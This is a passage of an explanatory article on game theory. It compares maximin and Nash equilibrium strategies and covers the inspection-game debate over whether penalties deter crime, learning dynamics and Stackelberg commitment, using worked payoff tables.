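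The players can also do better than either rule gives them. If Column always plays x and Row tosses a coin between x and y, Row expects 2 and Column expects 2.5. But Row must then resist always playing x, which would give Row 3. Column would get only 1 and would do better to leave the arrangement. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, treated maximin and equilibrium as distinct solutions and similarly argued that players need restraint and cooperation to gain more than maximin gives them.

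### An action that nobody wants

Ismail raises a different problem for maximin, using a game much like Harsanyi's. Row's payoffs are 5 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 5 in the bottom row, and Column's are 1 and 5 in the top row and 13 and 1 in the bottom row. In equilibrium, Row gets 3 and Column gets 4, the same amounts that maximin guarantees. Ismail then gives both players a third action, called "trick". With this action available, the case for maximin no longer holds, even though neither player would gain by switching to it from the original equilibrium.

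The same thing happens if we give each player in Harsanyi's game the option to walk away. A player who walks away gets 0, and one who stays while the other walks away gets −0.01. Walking away guarantees 0 while staying risks −0.01, so both players' maximin strategy is to walk away, and they get 0 each instead of 3/2 and 8/5. The original equilibrium remains, because a player who walked away from it would lose more than 1. Both players walking away is also an equilibrium, so equilibrium reasoning allows this worse outcome, but it is the only possible outcome if both players follow maximin.

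A risk of losing 0.01 shouldn't determine what the players do when payoffs above 1 are available. Ismail's remedy, later named the optimin criterion, again judges each possible agreement by its worst case, but ignores harm that a player wouldn't gain by causing. An agreement meets the criterion if no other agreement improves one player's worst case without making the other's worse.

Without randomising, the players in Harsanyi's game have four possible agreements:

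| Agreement | Row's worst case | Column's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 0 |

If they agree on (3, 1), Column can gain by switching to y, which leaves Row with 0. If they agree on (1, 4), Row can gain by switching to x, which leaves Column with 1, but Column can't gain by breaking the agreement. Only (1, 4) meets the criterion. Neither player gains by walking away from any of these four agreements, so having that option doesn't change the result.

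Ismail proves that every finite game has an agreement of this kind, even if the players don't randomise, and that in two-player zero-sum games the criterion selects the same strategies as maximin and equilibrium. But the players must know each other's payoffs, and they may also have to coordinate. In Chicken, the criterion selects both equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, so the drivers still have to decide who swerves.

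### Why the two rules part

Equilibrium depends on how a player's actions compare with one another against each action of the opponent. Maximin also depends on how much the player likes each of the opponent's actions. If we add to Row's payoffs an amount that depends only on the opponent's action, Row gets that amount whether Row plays x or y. Row's best responses therefore stay the same, but Row's guarantee may change.

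Two games that differ only in such amounts are strategically equivalent and have the same equilibria. Khan and colleagues note that Moulin and Vial introduced strategic equivalence for two-player games in 1978 and used it to characterise the games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game.

Harsanyi's game is one of them. To convert it:

1. Multiply Row's payoffs by 5 and Column's by 4. This changes the units but not the preferences.
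2. Subtract 5 from Row's payoffs when Column plays x, and add 6 when Column plays y.
3. Subtract 14 from Column's payoffs when Row plays x, and 16 when Row plays y.

The result is a zero-sum game:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 10, −10 | 6, −6 |
| **Row plays y** | 0, 0 | 16, −16 |

If Row plays x with probability p, Row expects 10p against x and 16 − 10p against y. These are equal at p = 4/5, so playing x four times in five is the maximin strategy and guarantees an expected payoff of 8. It is also the equilibrium strategy, as it was in Harsanyi's game. Row's best response to each of Column's strategies is the same in both games, but this mixture is Row's safest choice here and was risky in Harsanyi's game.

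Every cyclic two-by-two game without ties has the same equilibrium as some zero-sum game. No zero-sum game has the same equilibria as Chicken, because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in every zero-sum game but not in Chicken.

The added amounts can also separate the guarantee from the payoff that two cautious players actually get. Suppose Row receives a bonus of 10 in Harsanyi's game whenever Column plays one particular action:

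| Bonus | Row's maximin strategy | Row's security level | Row's payoff if both play maximin | Row's equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x one time in four | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 if Column plays y | always x | 3 | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 if Column plays x | always y | 2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The equilibrium strategies are the same in all three versions, and Column's expected payoff is 8/5 throughout. When the bonus comes with y, a cautious Row always plays x to guard against Column playing x. Row then gets more when both players use maximin than at equilibrium. When the bonus comes with x, Row gets less. Column's maximin strategy uses y three times in five, while the equilibrium strategy uses it only half the time, so a cautious Column gives Row the bonus on y more often. Neither player intends this effect. The next section covers Donald Wittman's work on how the two rules respond to changes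 in a player's incentives.

### When mutual caution beats equilibrium

Two maximin players can both do better than two equilibrium players. In Chicken, two maximin players both swerve and get 3 each, more than the 2 that each expects in the mixed equilibrium. Defenders of equilibrium often point out that it always gives each player at least the security level, but that level is only the least that a maximin player can expect.

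But Chicken has two other equilibria, and each pays one of the drivers 4. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in two-by-two games mutual maximin can never give both players more than every equilibrium does. If it did, both players would get more than their security levels, since every equilibrium pays at least that much. Row's maximin strategy would then have to do worse against one of Column's actions than against the other, because a strategy that did equally well against both would pay exactly the security level. The maximin strategy would also have to be a best response to the action it did worse against, or Row could raise the guaranteed payoff by shifting some probability. The same holds for Column. With only two actions each, these conditions make one of the cells an equilibrium in which at least one player gets no less than under mutual maximin, which contradicts the assumption that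 both get more under mutual maximin than in every equilibrium.

A third action for one player is enough to break the rule, as this example from the same paper demonstrates:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, Row mixes T and B equally and Column mixes L and R equally. Row expects 3/2 and Column expects 2. Under maximin, Column always plays L, and Row plays B with probability 2/3. Each then expects 7/3.

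Column never plays M under either rule, but M still changes Row's maximin strategy. M hurts Row most when Row plays T, so guarding against it pushes Row towards B. Both players gain from this because B happens to be better for both against L. Without M, Row's maximin strategy would be to play B only one time in four, and two maximin players would expect just 3/2 each.

The main example in Hargreaves Heap and Seven is a game in which the players have identical positions and three actions each:

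| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and each expects 5.75. The maximin strategy avoids x, which can yield 0, and chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It guarantees an expected payoff of at least 5.5, but when both players use it, each expects 6.125. This is more than in equilibrium because maximin players choose y much more often, and both get 8 when they choose it together.

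The purpose of this example is to test an argument from evolution. Economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition weeds out people and firms that don't maximise, which suggests that equilibrium players should drive out maximin players. Suppose each member of a population always follows one of the two rules and meets others at random. Their expected payoffs are:

| | Against a maximin player | Against an equilibrium player |
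|---|---|---|
| **Maximin player** | 6.125 | 5.75 |
| **Equilibrium player** | 5.625 | 5.75 |

Maximin players do as well as equilibrium players against equilibrium opponents, and better than them against maximin opponents. A few maximin players could therefore spread through a population of equilibrium players, but not the reverse.

This result depends on limiting the population to two types. Someone who always plays y would expect 7.625 against a maximin player, more than the 6.125 that maximin players get against each other. Such players would multiply at first, but they wouldn't hurt the maximin players, who get 6.5 against y.

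Hargreaves Heap and Seven answer this objection with a second game, in which the numbers from 1 to 9 only rank the outcomes and players don't randomise. The players again have identical positions, so the table gives only the payoffs of the player who chooses the row:

| | Opponent plays x | Opponent plays y | Opponent plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **Player plays y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
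| **Player plays z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The worst payoffs from x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both choose y and get 5 each. A player who knows that the other will choose z does best with x, but even then gets 7 while the maximin player gets 8. Comparing these two payoffs requires a common scale, which an evolutionary model has if payoffs stand for reproductive success. In an ordinary game, the player choosing x cares only that 7 is more than the 6 from choosing z.

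### How often it happens

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when both players have at least two actions and at least one has three or more, mutual maximin beats every equilibrium for both players in some games, and still does after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs. No such games exist with fewer actions. But the opposite ranking is equally robust and requires only two actions per player.

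Adding amounts that depend on the opponent's action can reverse the ranking of mutual maximin and equilibrium payoffs. In one version of the first three-by-three game, z is the maximin action for both players, mutual maximin gives 6 and the equilibrium gives 5.25. Adding 1 to each player's payoffs when the opponent plays y and subtracting 1 when the opponent plays z lowers the mutual maximin payoff to 5 but leaves the equilibrium payoff at 5.25. The maximin action is still z, and it still guarantees 4. Best responses and security levels are the same in both versions, so an analyst who looked only at these could not tell the versions apart.

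To find out how common each ranking is, Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined all 60,480 three-by-three games in which the players have identical positions and rank the nine outcomes without ties. A third of these have exactly one equilibrium in pure strategies. Among them, mutual maximin gives the same outcome as the equilibrium in 72.72% of games, a better one for both players in 3.86% and a worse one for both in 23.42%. Neither rule is superior across the board, as they conclude, but equilibrium is better about six times as often when the outcomes differ. Maximin's advantage is that its worst possible outcome is better than the equilibrium strategy's in 27.28% of these games.

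A list of all possible games gives no extra weight to the ones that matter in practice, so the paper also compares the rules in some standard economic models. In one model of an arms race, two sides each have 100 units of resources to divide between arms and production, and each side's share of the total output equals its share of the arms. In equilibrium, both put 50 into arms and get 50. A maximin player prepares for the worst case, an opponent who puts all 100 into arms. That opponent produces nothing, so the two sides would split only the player's output, which shrinks as the player arms more. The player does best against this opponent by putting about 41.4 into arms. If both sides do this, each gets about 58.6.

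In this model, both sides gain from preparing for the worst, but the result is again unstable. If one side puts 41.4 into arms, the other's best response is to put in about 49.6, which raises its own payoff by less than 1 and cuts the first side's by about 9.

In a model of two firms that choose how much to produce, their capacity determines whether they earn more when both play maximin or when both play the equilibrium. The break-even output is the total output at which the price falls to the firms' cost per unit. If each firm's capacity is between one-third and two-thirds of that output, both earn more with maximin, because they produce less and keep the price up. Above two-thirds, both earn more at the equilibrium, because under maximin each firm produces too little, to guard against the other producing at full capacity. If each firm could supply the whole break-even output alone, the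 maximin choice for each is to produce nothing.

All these comparisons are between a pair of cautious players and a pair of equilibrium players. They are relevant to which habits might survive in a population, but a single player can choose only their own strategy, and its value depends on what the opponent is likely to do.

### What people do in unprofitable games

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested the two rules in the laboratory. Each subject played one of two unprofitable three-by-three games, in which maximin guaranteed as much as the equilibrium payoff but the maximin strategies did not form an equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy was riskier in one game than in the other, so the experiment could show whether people avoid equilibrium strategies because of the risk, as one would expect from the argument for maximin.

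Neither maximin nor equilibrium accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game, and the subjects had not settled on one of them by the end of the experiment. How well one rule predicted choices compared with the other depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was. These results support the doubts about equilibrium that Aumann and Harsanyi expressed, but not Harsanyi's conclusion that players will turn to maximin instead.

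Models of learning may explain why practice didn't help. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer studied a class of three-by-three unprofitable games in which players adjust their choices in response to experience. Neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy was stable under the learning processes they considered. Play could move towards the games' mixed equilibrium, away from it or around it, depending on the game and the process.

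Results from two-by-two games are similar. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, Noussair and Willinger (2011) let subjects choose the probabilities of their actions directly, so the experimenters did not have to infer them from a series of single choices. The chosen probabilities differed greatly from both the equilibrium and the maximin strategies. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, predicted the average choices well.

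*When are mixed equilibria relevant?* (2021) reports an experiment with two games, each with a unique equilibrium mixture and a different, unique maximin mixture. The equilibrium mixtures predicted behaviour better than the maximin mixtures in every version of the experiment. They did relatively well when each subject's payoff depended on the average behaviour of the whole group. When subjects instead met one randomly chosen opponent at a time, the best prediction in most versions was that subjects would use all their actions equally often.

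## How does a change in one side's payoffs change the best strategy?

Suppose that Row's best outcome in Harsanyi's game becomes more valuable, so that its payoff rises from 3 to 6:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 6, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

Row now has more to gain from x, but in equilibrium Row still plays x four times in five, and only Column's strategy changes. If Column plays x with probability q, Row expects 6q from x and 2 − q from y. These are equal at q = 2/7, so Column's probability of playing x falls from 1/2 to 2/7.

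The bigger prize raises Row's expected payoff only from 3/2 to 12/7, or by about 0.21. If Column had gone on playing x half the time, Row could have averaged 3 by always playing x. But Column now plays x less often, and the top-left cell occurs 23% of the time instead of 40%. If the prize is worth a, Column plays x with probability 2/(a + 1) and Row expects 2a/(a + 1), which stays below 2 however large a becomes. Column's expected payoff remains 8/5 throughout.

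### Each player's mix depends on the other's payoffs

The same thing happens in every cyclic two-by-two game. Let Row's payoffs be a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and let Column's payoffs in the same cells be a′, b′, c′ and d′. Each player's equilibrium mix makes the other indifferent, so:

- Column plays x with probability (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).
- Row plays x with probability (d′ − c′)/(a′ − b′ − c′ + d′).

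Each player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs. A change in Row's payoffs therefore affects only Column's equilibrium strategy, as long as the best responses still form a cycle.

Rasmusen (1996), in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, gives an extreme example based on tennis. A receiver gets 9 for correctly expecting a serve to the forehand, 6 for correctly expecting one to the backhand, and 0 for a wrong guess. In equilibrium, the receiver expects a forehand serve with probability 0.4. If the payoff for correctly expecting a forehand serve rises from 9 to 90, that probability stays at 0.4 because it depends on the server's payoffs, which have not changed. The server's probability of serving to the forehand falls from 0.4 to 0.0625.

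The reason is easier to see in a population. When the prize for x rises, people in Row's position start to play x more. People in Column's position then do better with y and switch to it, which makes x less rewarding. If behaviour settles, it must be where both groups are indifferent again, with Row's group back at four-fifths.

The formulas also apply to the mixed equilibrium in Chicken, where raising one of a player's payoffs can lower that player's expected payoff. Suppose Row's payoff for driving on while Column swerves rises from 4 to 5. Row is now indifferent when Column swerves a third of the time instead of half the time. Row's expected payoff falls from 2 to 5/3, and the chance of a crash rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The two equilibria in which only one driver swerves stay the same.

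### Maximin depends on a player's own payoffs

A maximin player does respond to the larger payoff in Harsanyi's game. Row's maximin strategy was to play x with probability 1/4. With the payoff of 6, it is to play x with probability 1/7, which guarantees Row an expected payoff of 12/7 whatever Column does. Column's maximin strategy stays the same because Column's payoffs have not changed.

Row's own payoffs matter under maximin, but a larger payoff for x makes Row play x less often. Row now does better than before if Column plays x, so the worst case is now that Column plays y. Row guards against that by playing y more often.

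The same effect appears in the imaginary zero-sum game that has Row's payoffs. *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) starts from an observation by von Neumann and Morgenstern about such games and extends it to larger tables. If Row wants to match and Row's payoff for one of the matches rises, both players use the actions that lead to that match less often. Row's maximin strategy and Column's equilibrium strategy are both solutions of this imaginary game, so Row's probability of using the action that leads to that match falls from 1/4 to 1/7, and Column's falls from 1/2 to 2/7.

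Which way the best strategy shifts depends on which payoff changes. If Row's payoff in the top-right cell of the original game rises from 0 to 1, Row's maximin probability of playing x rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the worst outcome of x is now less bad for Row.

Donald Wittman studied how strategies respond to incentives in *Counter-intuitive results in game theory* (1985) and in a 1993 paper comparing Nash equilibrium and maximin. The two rules predict different reactions to a change in incentives because a player's equilibrium mix of strategies does not depend on that player's own payoffs, while a maximin mix depends only on them.

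### The inspection game

Much of the argument over this result has been about crime. In an inspection game, one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) describe the payoffs with four numbers. The offender gains g from the offence and loses a penalty p if caught. The inspector loses k by inspecting and gains a reward r for catching an offender.

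| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizen offends** | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Citizen complies** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

Because the penalty is larger than the gain and the reward is larger than the cost of inspecting, the best responses form a cycle. If nobody inspects, the citizen should offend. If the citizen offends, the inspector should inspect. Once the inspector inspects, the citizen should comply, and once the citizen complies, the inspector should stop inspecting.

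To find the equilibrium, we make each player indifferent:

1. Inspecting costs k and brings r if the citizen offends, so the inspector is indifferent when the offence rate is k/r.
2. Offending brings g and costs p if the inspector inspects, so the citizen is indifferent when the inspection rate is g/p.

In Rauhut and Junker's experiment, the gain from an offence was 5, an inspection cost 5, and the reward for catching an offender was 10. With a penalty of 6, the predicted offence rate is 1/2 and the predicted inspection rate is 5/6. With a penalty of 25, the predicted inspection rate falls to 1/5, but the predicted offence rate is still 1/2. An offender's expected penalty is 5 in both cases, because the drop in inspections offsets the more severe penalty.

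The inspection game is unprofitable because each player's expected payoff in equilibrium is 0, which each can also guarantee, the citizen by complying and the inspector by not inspecting. These maximin strategies don't form an equilibrium, since a citizen who knew that nobody was inspecting would offend. A maximin citizen complies whenever the penalty exceeds the gain from offending, so raising the penalty further doesn't change the citizen's strategy either.

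In this table, an undetected offence does the inspector no harm, which would usually be untrue for a police force. Suppose instead that each offence does the inspector 4 units of harm, whether or not the inspector catches the offender. The harm doesn't depend on the inspector's own action, so it doesn't change the equilibrium strategies. But the inspector's maximin strategy is now to inspect two times in five, which guarantees −2, the same as the equilibrium payoff. If the harm rises to 6, the maximin strategy is to inspect three times in five, while the equilibrium inspection rate is still g/p. The game remains unprofitable until the harm exceeds the reward of 10. Above 10, the equilibrium gives the inspector more than any strategy can guarantee.

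### Tsebelis and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this equilibrium to attack a common view of deterrence. In 1968, the economist Gary Becker had modelled offenders as people who weigh the gain from a crime against the probability and size of the penalty. If the probability of getting caught is fixed, a higher penalty should reduce crime by making it less attractive.

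Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected that the probability is not fixed. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, because the weather doesn't respond to their plans, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who do respond. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating such an opponent like the weather, and found examples in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations.

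When the penalty in the numerical example rises from 6 to 25, an inspection rate of 5/6 gives offending an expected payoff of about −16. Citizens stop offending, so inspections are no longer worthwhile and inspectors cut back. Once they inspect less than one time in five, offending becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves the amount of crime unchanged.

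Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, concluded that a government has to change the police's payoffs to reduce crime. In the example, halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the reward for catching an offender would cut the offence rate from 1/2 to 1/4. Higher penalties are still useful in this model because they let the police hold crime at the same level with fewer inspections.

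Treating the chance of inspection as fixed is a fallacy only if the inspector responds to how people behave. If a speed camera checks one car in five however many people speed, drivers can use Becker's calculation, and a high enough fine will deter them from speeding.

### Who receives the fine?

The result requires that the penalty affect only the offender. In *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) argue that this is unrealistic and support this with a model of tax evasion by Luis Corchón. A taxpayer owes tax T. If an audit catches an evader, the tax office collects the tax plus a fine of dT. An audit costs c.

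In the notation of the inspection game, the evader gains T, and the penalty and the reward are both (1 + d)T. The evasion rate is therefore c/((1 + d)T), and the audit rate is 1/(1 + d). Suppose the tax is 10 and an audit costs 3. Raising the fine from half the unpaid tax to twice the unpaid tax cuts the evasion rate from 1/5 to 1/10 and the audit rate from 2/3 to 1/3. The tax office's expected revenue after audit costs rises from 8 to 9.

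Chiarini and Marzano conclude that tougher penalties deter crime if the government can enforce them. But the offence rate in their model is still k/r. The fine reduces evasion because the tax office keeps it, which gives the office more reason to audit. A traffic warden on a fixed salary has no such incentive, so Tsebelis's result still holds for wardens. Police officers who earn more credit for solving crimes that carry heavy sentences fall between these two cases.

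### More players and repeated meetings

Other critics questioned whether a single meeting between two players is a good model of law enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco and Ordeshook each criticised parts of Tsebelis's argument. Bianco wanted a repeated game, in which the players could react to each other's past behaviour.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991) accepted in *Crime and Punishment* that the result holds in some games but showed that it fails in others. Whether a player's own payoffs matter depends on how that player is linked to other players, including those in a similar position.

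An example with two drivers and one police officer shows how such a link can work. Each driver gains 7 from speeding and loses 16 if the officer stops them. The officer loses 3 by patrolling and gains 4 from a stop. The officer can stop only one car, so if both drivers speed, a patrol is equally likely to stop either one. In equilibrium, each driver speeds half the time and the officer patrols 7/12 of the time.

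Now suppose the first driver's penalty rises to 21 while the second driver's stays at 16:

| | First driver speeds | Second driver speeds | Officer patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both penalties 16** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/12 |
| **First driver's penalty 21** | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The first driver's penalty now affects that driver's own behaviour. The second driver speeds more, so a patrol is more likely to stop the second car instead of the first. This keeps the first driver indifferent despite the higher penalty. The chance that at least one of them speeds is 3/4 in both cases, because that probability makes the officer indifferent. If both penalties rise to 21, both drivers go back to speeding half the time.

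### Large changes and finer choices

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named Tsebelis's result the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and argued that it rarely applies. They showed that it fails if the policy-maker moves first. An inspector who moves first and profits from catching offenders may inspect slightly too rarely to deter them, so rewarding inspectors can increase crime. They also found that when the players move simultaneously, the proposition holds only if the players have a limited set of separate actions and the change in payoffs is small enough.

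A large enough change can end the cycle. If the penalty in the inspection game falls from 6 to 4, it is less than the gain of 5. Offending is then better whether or not the inspector inspects, so inspectors always inspect and citizens always offend, which raises the offence rate from 1/2 to 1. In this model, a government can therefore reduce crime by raising a penalty from below the gain to above it, but not by raising it further.

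The proposition also requires discrete actions, such as offending or complying, but people can often choose how far to break a rule. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen compared discrete choices to those of a shopper who must buy fifty apples or none. The shopper may buy none even after the price falls, but might buy two or three if the shop sold single apples.

We can see the effect in a small model of speeding. A driver who exceeds the limit by s gains s − s²/2 and pays a fine of Fs if caught. The police catch the driver with probability e, which costs them e²/2, and a catch is worth s to them. Then:

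1. The driver's best choice is s = 1 − Fe.
2. The police's best choice is e = s.
3. Both conditions hold only when s = e = 1/(1 + F).

Raising F from 1 to 3 cuts both the excess speed and the probability of getting caught from 1/2 to 1/4. The police still respond to the lower speed by enforcing less, but not enough to undo the effect of the fine. Neither side randomises. The fine affects the driver's choice because the driver weighs a little more speed against a slightly larger fine.

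In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied with two further models in which penalties affect only the police. In one model, neither side has complete information about the other, and in the second, the players have more than two strategies. Franckx (2002) reports in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* that Tsebelis attributed Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's results to nonlinear payoffs. The squared terms in the speeding model have this effect. Without them, and with a constant cost per unit of police effort, the driver would choose an intermediate speed only when indifferent between all speeds, and the average speed would again depend only on the police's payoffs.

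Which side of the dispute is right depends partly on the kind of offence. The model with squared terms suits speeding better, because each extra mile per hour saves less time than the last and drivers can easily slow down a little. It suits burglary less well, because a burglar either breaks into a house or doesn't.

Franckx examined the cases in between, where an offender can choose among several levels of compliance. Suppose a factory can spend 10, 6 or nothing on pollution control, and only 10 meets the legal standard. The fine for spending nothing is 20, and an inspection costs the agency 6. Catching a factory that spends nothing is worth 12 to the agency, and catching one that spends 6 is worth 4.

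If the fine for spending 6 is 10, the factory never spends 6. It spends 10 half the time and nothing half the time, and the agency inspects half the time. Small changes to either fine don't alter how often the factory chooses each spending level. But if the fine for spending 6 falls to 5, the factory stops spending 10. It spends nothing a quarter of the time and 6 the rest of the time, and the agency inspects two times in five.

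Fines therefore determine which levels the factory mixes between, while the agency's payoffs determine how often the factory chooses each one. In this example, the lower fine for a partial violation halves the rate of the worst violation, but the factory never fully complies. Small changes in the fines don't affect the factory's mix in this model, as Tsebelis had argued, but large changes do, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had argued.

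### When a player has a dominant action

If a player has a dominant action, only that player's own payoffs determine what they do. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual silence gives each suspect 3, confessing always gives a suspect 1 more than silence. If a penalty of 1/2 is subtracted from Row's payoff for confessing, confessing is still dominant for Row, but a penalty of 2 makes silence dominant.

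A penalty for confessing doesn't change Row's choice until it is large enough to make Row stay silent. If only Row faces it, Column still confesses, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 4. If both suspects face it, both stay silent and get 3 each. In this game, a large enough penalty works as its designer would hope, partly because nobody has to decide whether to enforce it.

A player without a dominant action may change strategy when the other player's payoffs change. In the inspection game, if the penalty falls below the gain from offending, offending becomes the citizen's dominant action. The citizen then always offends, so the inspector always inspects, even though the inspector's own payoffs have not changed. To predict the effect of a new penalty or reward, an analyst therefore first has to check whether it creates or removes a dominant action.

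### Learning by imitation

Citizens and inspectors might not calculate an equilibrium at all. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, modelled groups of people who copy others with higher payoffs. Let u be the share of citizens who offend and v the share of inspectors who inspect. In very large groups, these shares change at rates proportional to:

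- u(1 − u)(g − pv) for citizens
- v(1 − v)(ru − k) for inspectors

Offending spreads when inspections are rarer than g/p, and inspecting spreads when offences are more common than k/r. The two rates circle around the equilibrium without settling there. Over a full cycle, the inspection rate v returns to its starting value, so ru − k, which determines whether v rises or falls, must average zero. The offence rate u therefore averages k/r. The penalty affects how high and low the offence rate swings, but still not its average.

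Ishikawa and Fontanari then replaced the unlimited populations with finite ones in simulations of, for example, 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, where chance determines who meets and copies whom. If the last offender switches to complying, no offender is left to copy, so crime never returns, and the same is true of compliance once everyone offends. Each group must eventually end up with only one action.

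The penalty now matters because it affects which action is likely to die out. In simulations that started with half the citizens offending and half the inspectors inspecting, crime almost always disappeared if the penalty was very high or only slightly above the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between. When the penalty is only slightly above the gain, all the inspectors usually start inspecting before crime disappears, and citizens then gradually learn to comply.

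Very high penalties work for a less convincing reason. A player's chance of copying another depends on the difference between their payoffs, divided by the largest such difference in the game, so a huge penalty makes inspectors adjust more slowly even though it doesn't change their payoffs. Offenders who get caught still switch quickly, so crime can vanish before the inspectors relax. If real inspectors kept adjusting at their usual speed, the advantage of very high penalties would shrink or disappear.

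Penalties also have no effect in the model when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens. The starting offence rate then decides the outcome. If it is above k/r, all the inspectors soon inspect, and crime dies out. If it is below k/r, they all soon stop inspecting. When offences then rise, no inspector resumes, because none has an inspecting colleague to copy, and eventually every citizen offends.

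Real police forces can resume abandoned patrols, and people can think of committing a crime without seeing anyone else do it. If even a few people occasionally try an action that has died out, neither crime nor compliance disappears for good. Crime could still be rare for long periods under a high penalty, but the probability that it dies out would no longer measure how well the penalty works.

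## What changes when a player can commit, threaten or meet the opponent again?

In the games so far, the players choose at the same time, meet once and can't bind themselves to anything. Without these assumptions, the best strategy can change even if the payoffs stay the same.

Suppose Row can commit to a strategy in Harsanyi's game, meaning that Row fixes it first and Column sees and believes the commitment. Column learns Row's probabilities but not which action Row's lottery picks.

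| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

Column's best response is x as long as Row plays x less than 80% of the time. While Column plays x, Row's expected payoff rises with the probability that Row plays x. Row should therefore commit to playing x just under 80% of the time, which gives an expected payoff of almost 2.6, compared with 1.5 at the equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

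In equilibrium, Row also plays x four times in five, but has no reason to prefer that mix to any other. A Row who commits does have a reason, because playing x any more often would make Column switch to y. Commitment hardly changes Row's strategy, but Row gains because Column stops mixing and always plays x.

Column can gain by committing too. If Column plays x just under half the time, Row's best response is y, and Column expects almost 2 instead of 1.6. Neither player gains at the other's expense here, since Column still expects about 1.6 when Row commits, and Row still expects about 1.5 when Column commits.

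The player who commits is the leader, and the other player is the follower. Game theorists call such games Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one firm sets its output before the other. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) defines a player's commitment value as the payoff that the player can secure as leader. In Harsanyi's game, this value is 2.6 for Row and 2 for Column.

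### Why a leader who can mix never loses by it

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games the leader's payoffs are at least as high as in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. For Nash equilibria, this is because the leader can commit to their strategy from the equilibrium they like best. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

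The assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour is fairly weak. As Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, a leader can generally shift their strategy slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants. That is why Row plays x just under four times in five.

A leader also does at least as well by committing as in any correlated equilibrium. The device with three results in Chicken shows why. It gave Row 8/3 on average. Two times in three, Column's instruction was to swerve, and Row drove on in half of those cases and expected 3.5. One time in three, Column's instruction was to drive on, and Row swerved and got 1. A Row who can commit can get the better case every time, without the device, by publicly committing to drive on half the time. Column is willing to swerve against this mixture, just as when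 instructed to, so Row expects 3.5. The same works for any correlated equilibrium, because at least one of the follower's instructions gives the leader at least the overall average, and the leader can commit to the mixture that goes with it. In Chicken, Row can do even better by committing to drive on every time, which brings 4.

The result depends on the leader being able to commit to a mixed strategy. A leader who can commit only to a single action may get more or less than in equilibrium, according to *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024). In Harsanyi's game, Row would get 0 by committing to x and 1 by committing to y, compared with 1.5 from simultaneous play.

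The gains also disappear when interests are completely opposed. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that maximin, equilibrium and commitment all lead to the same answer in a zero-sum game. An opponent who knows the probabilities of a player's optimal mix can't exploit them, and the player doesn't gain by announcing them.

In other games, a leader may even want to use a dominated action. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example:

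| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

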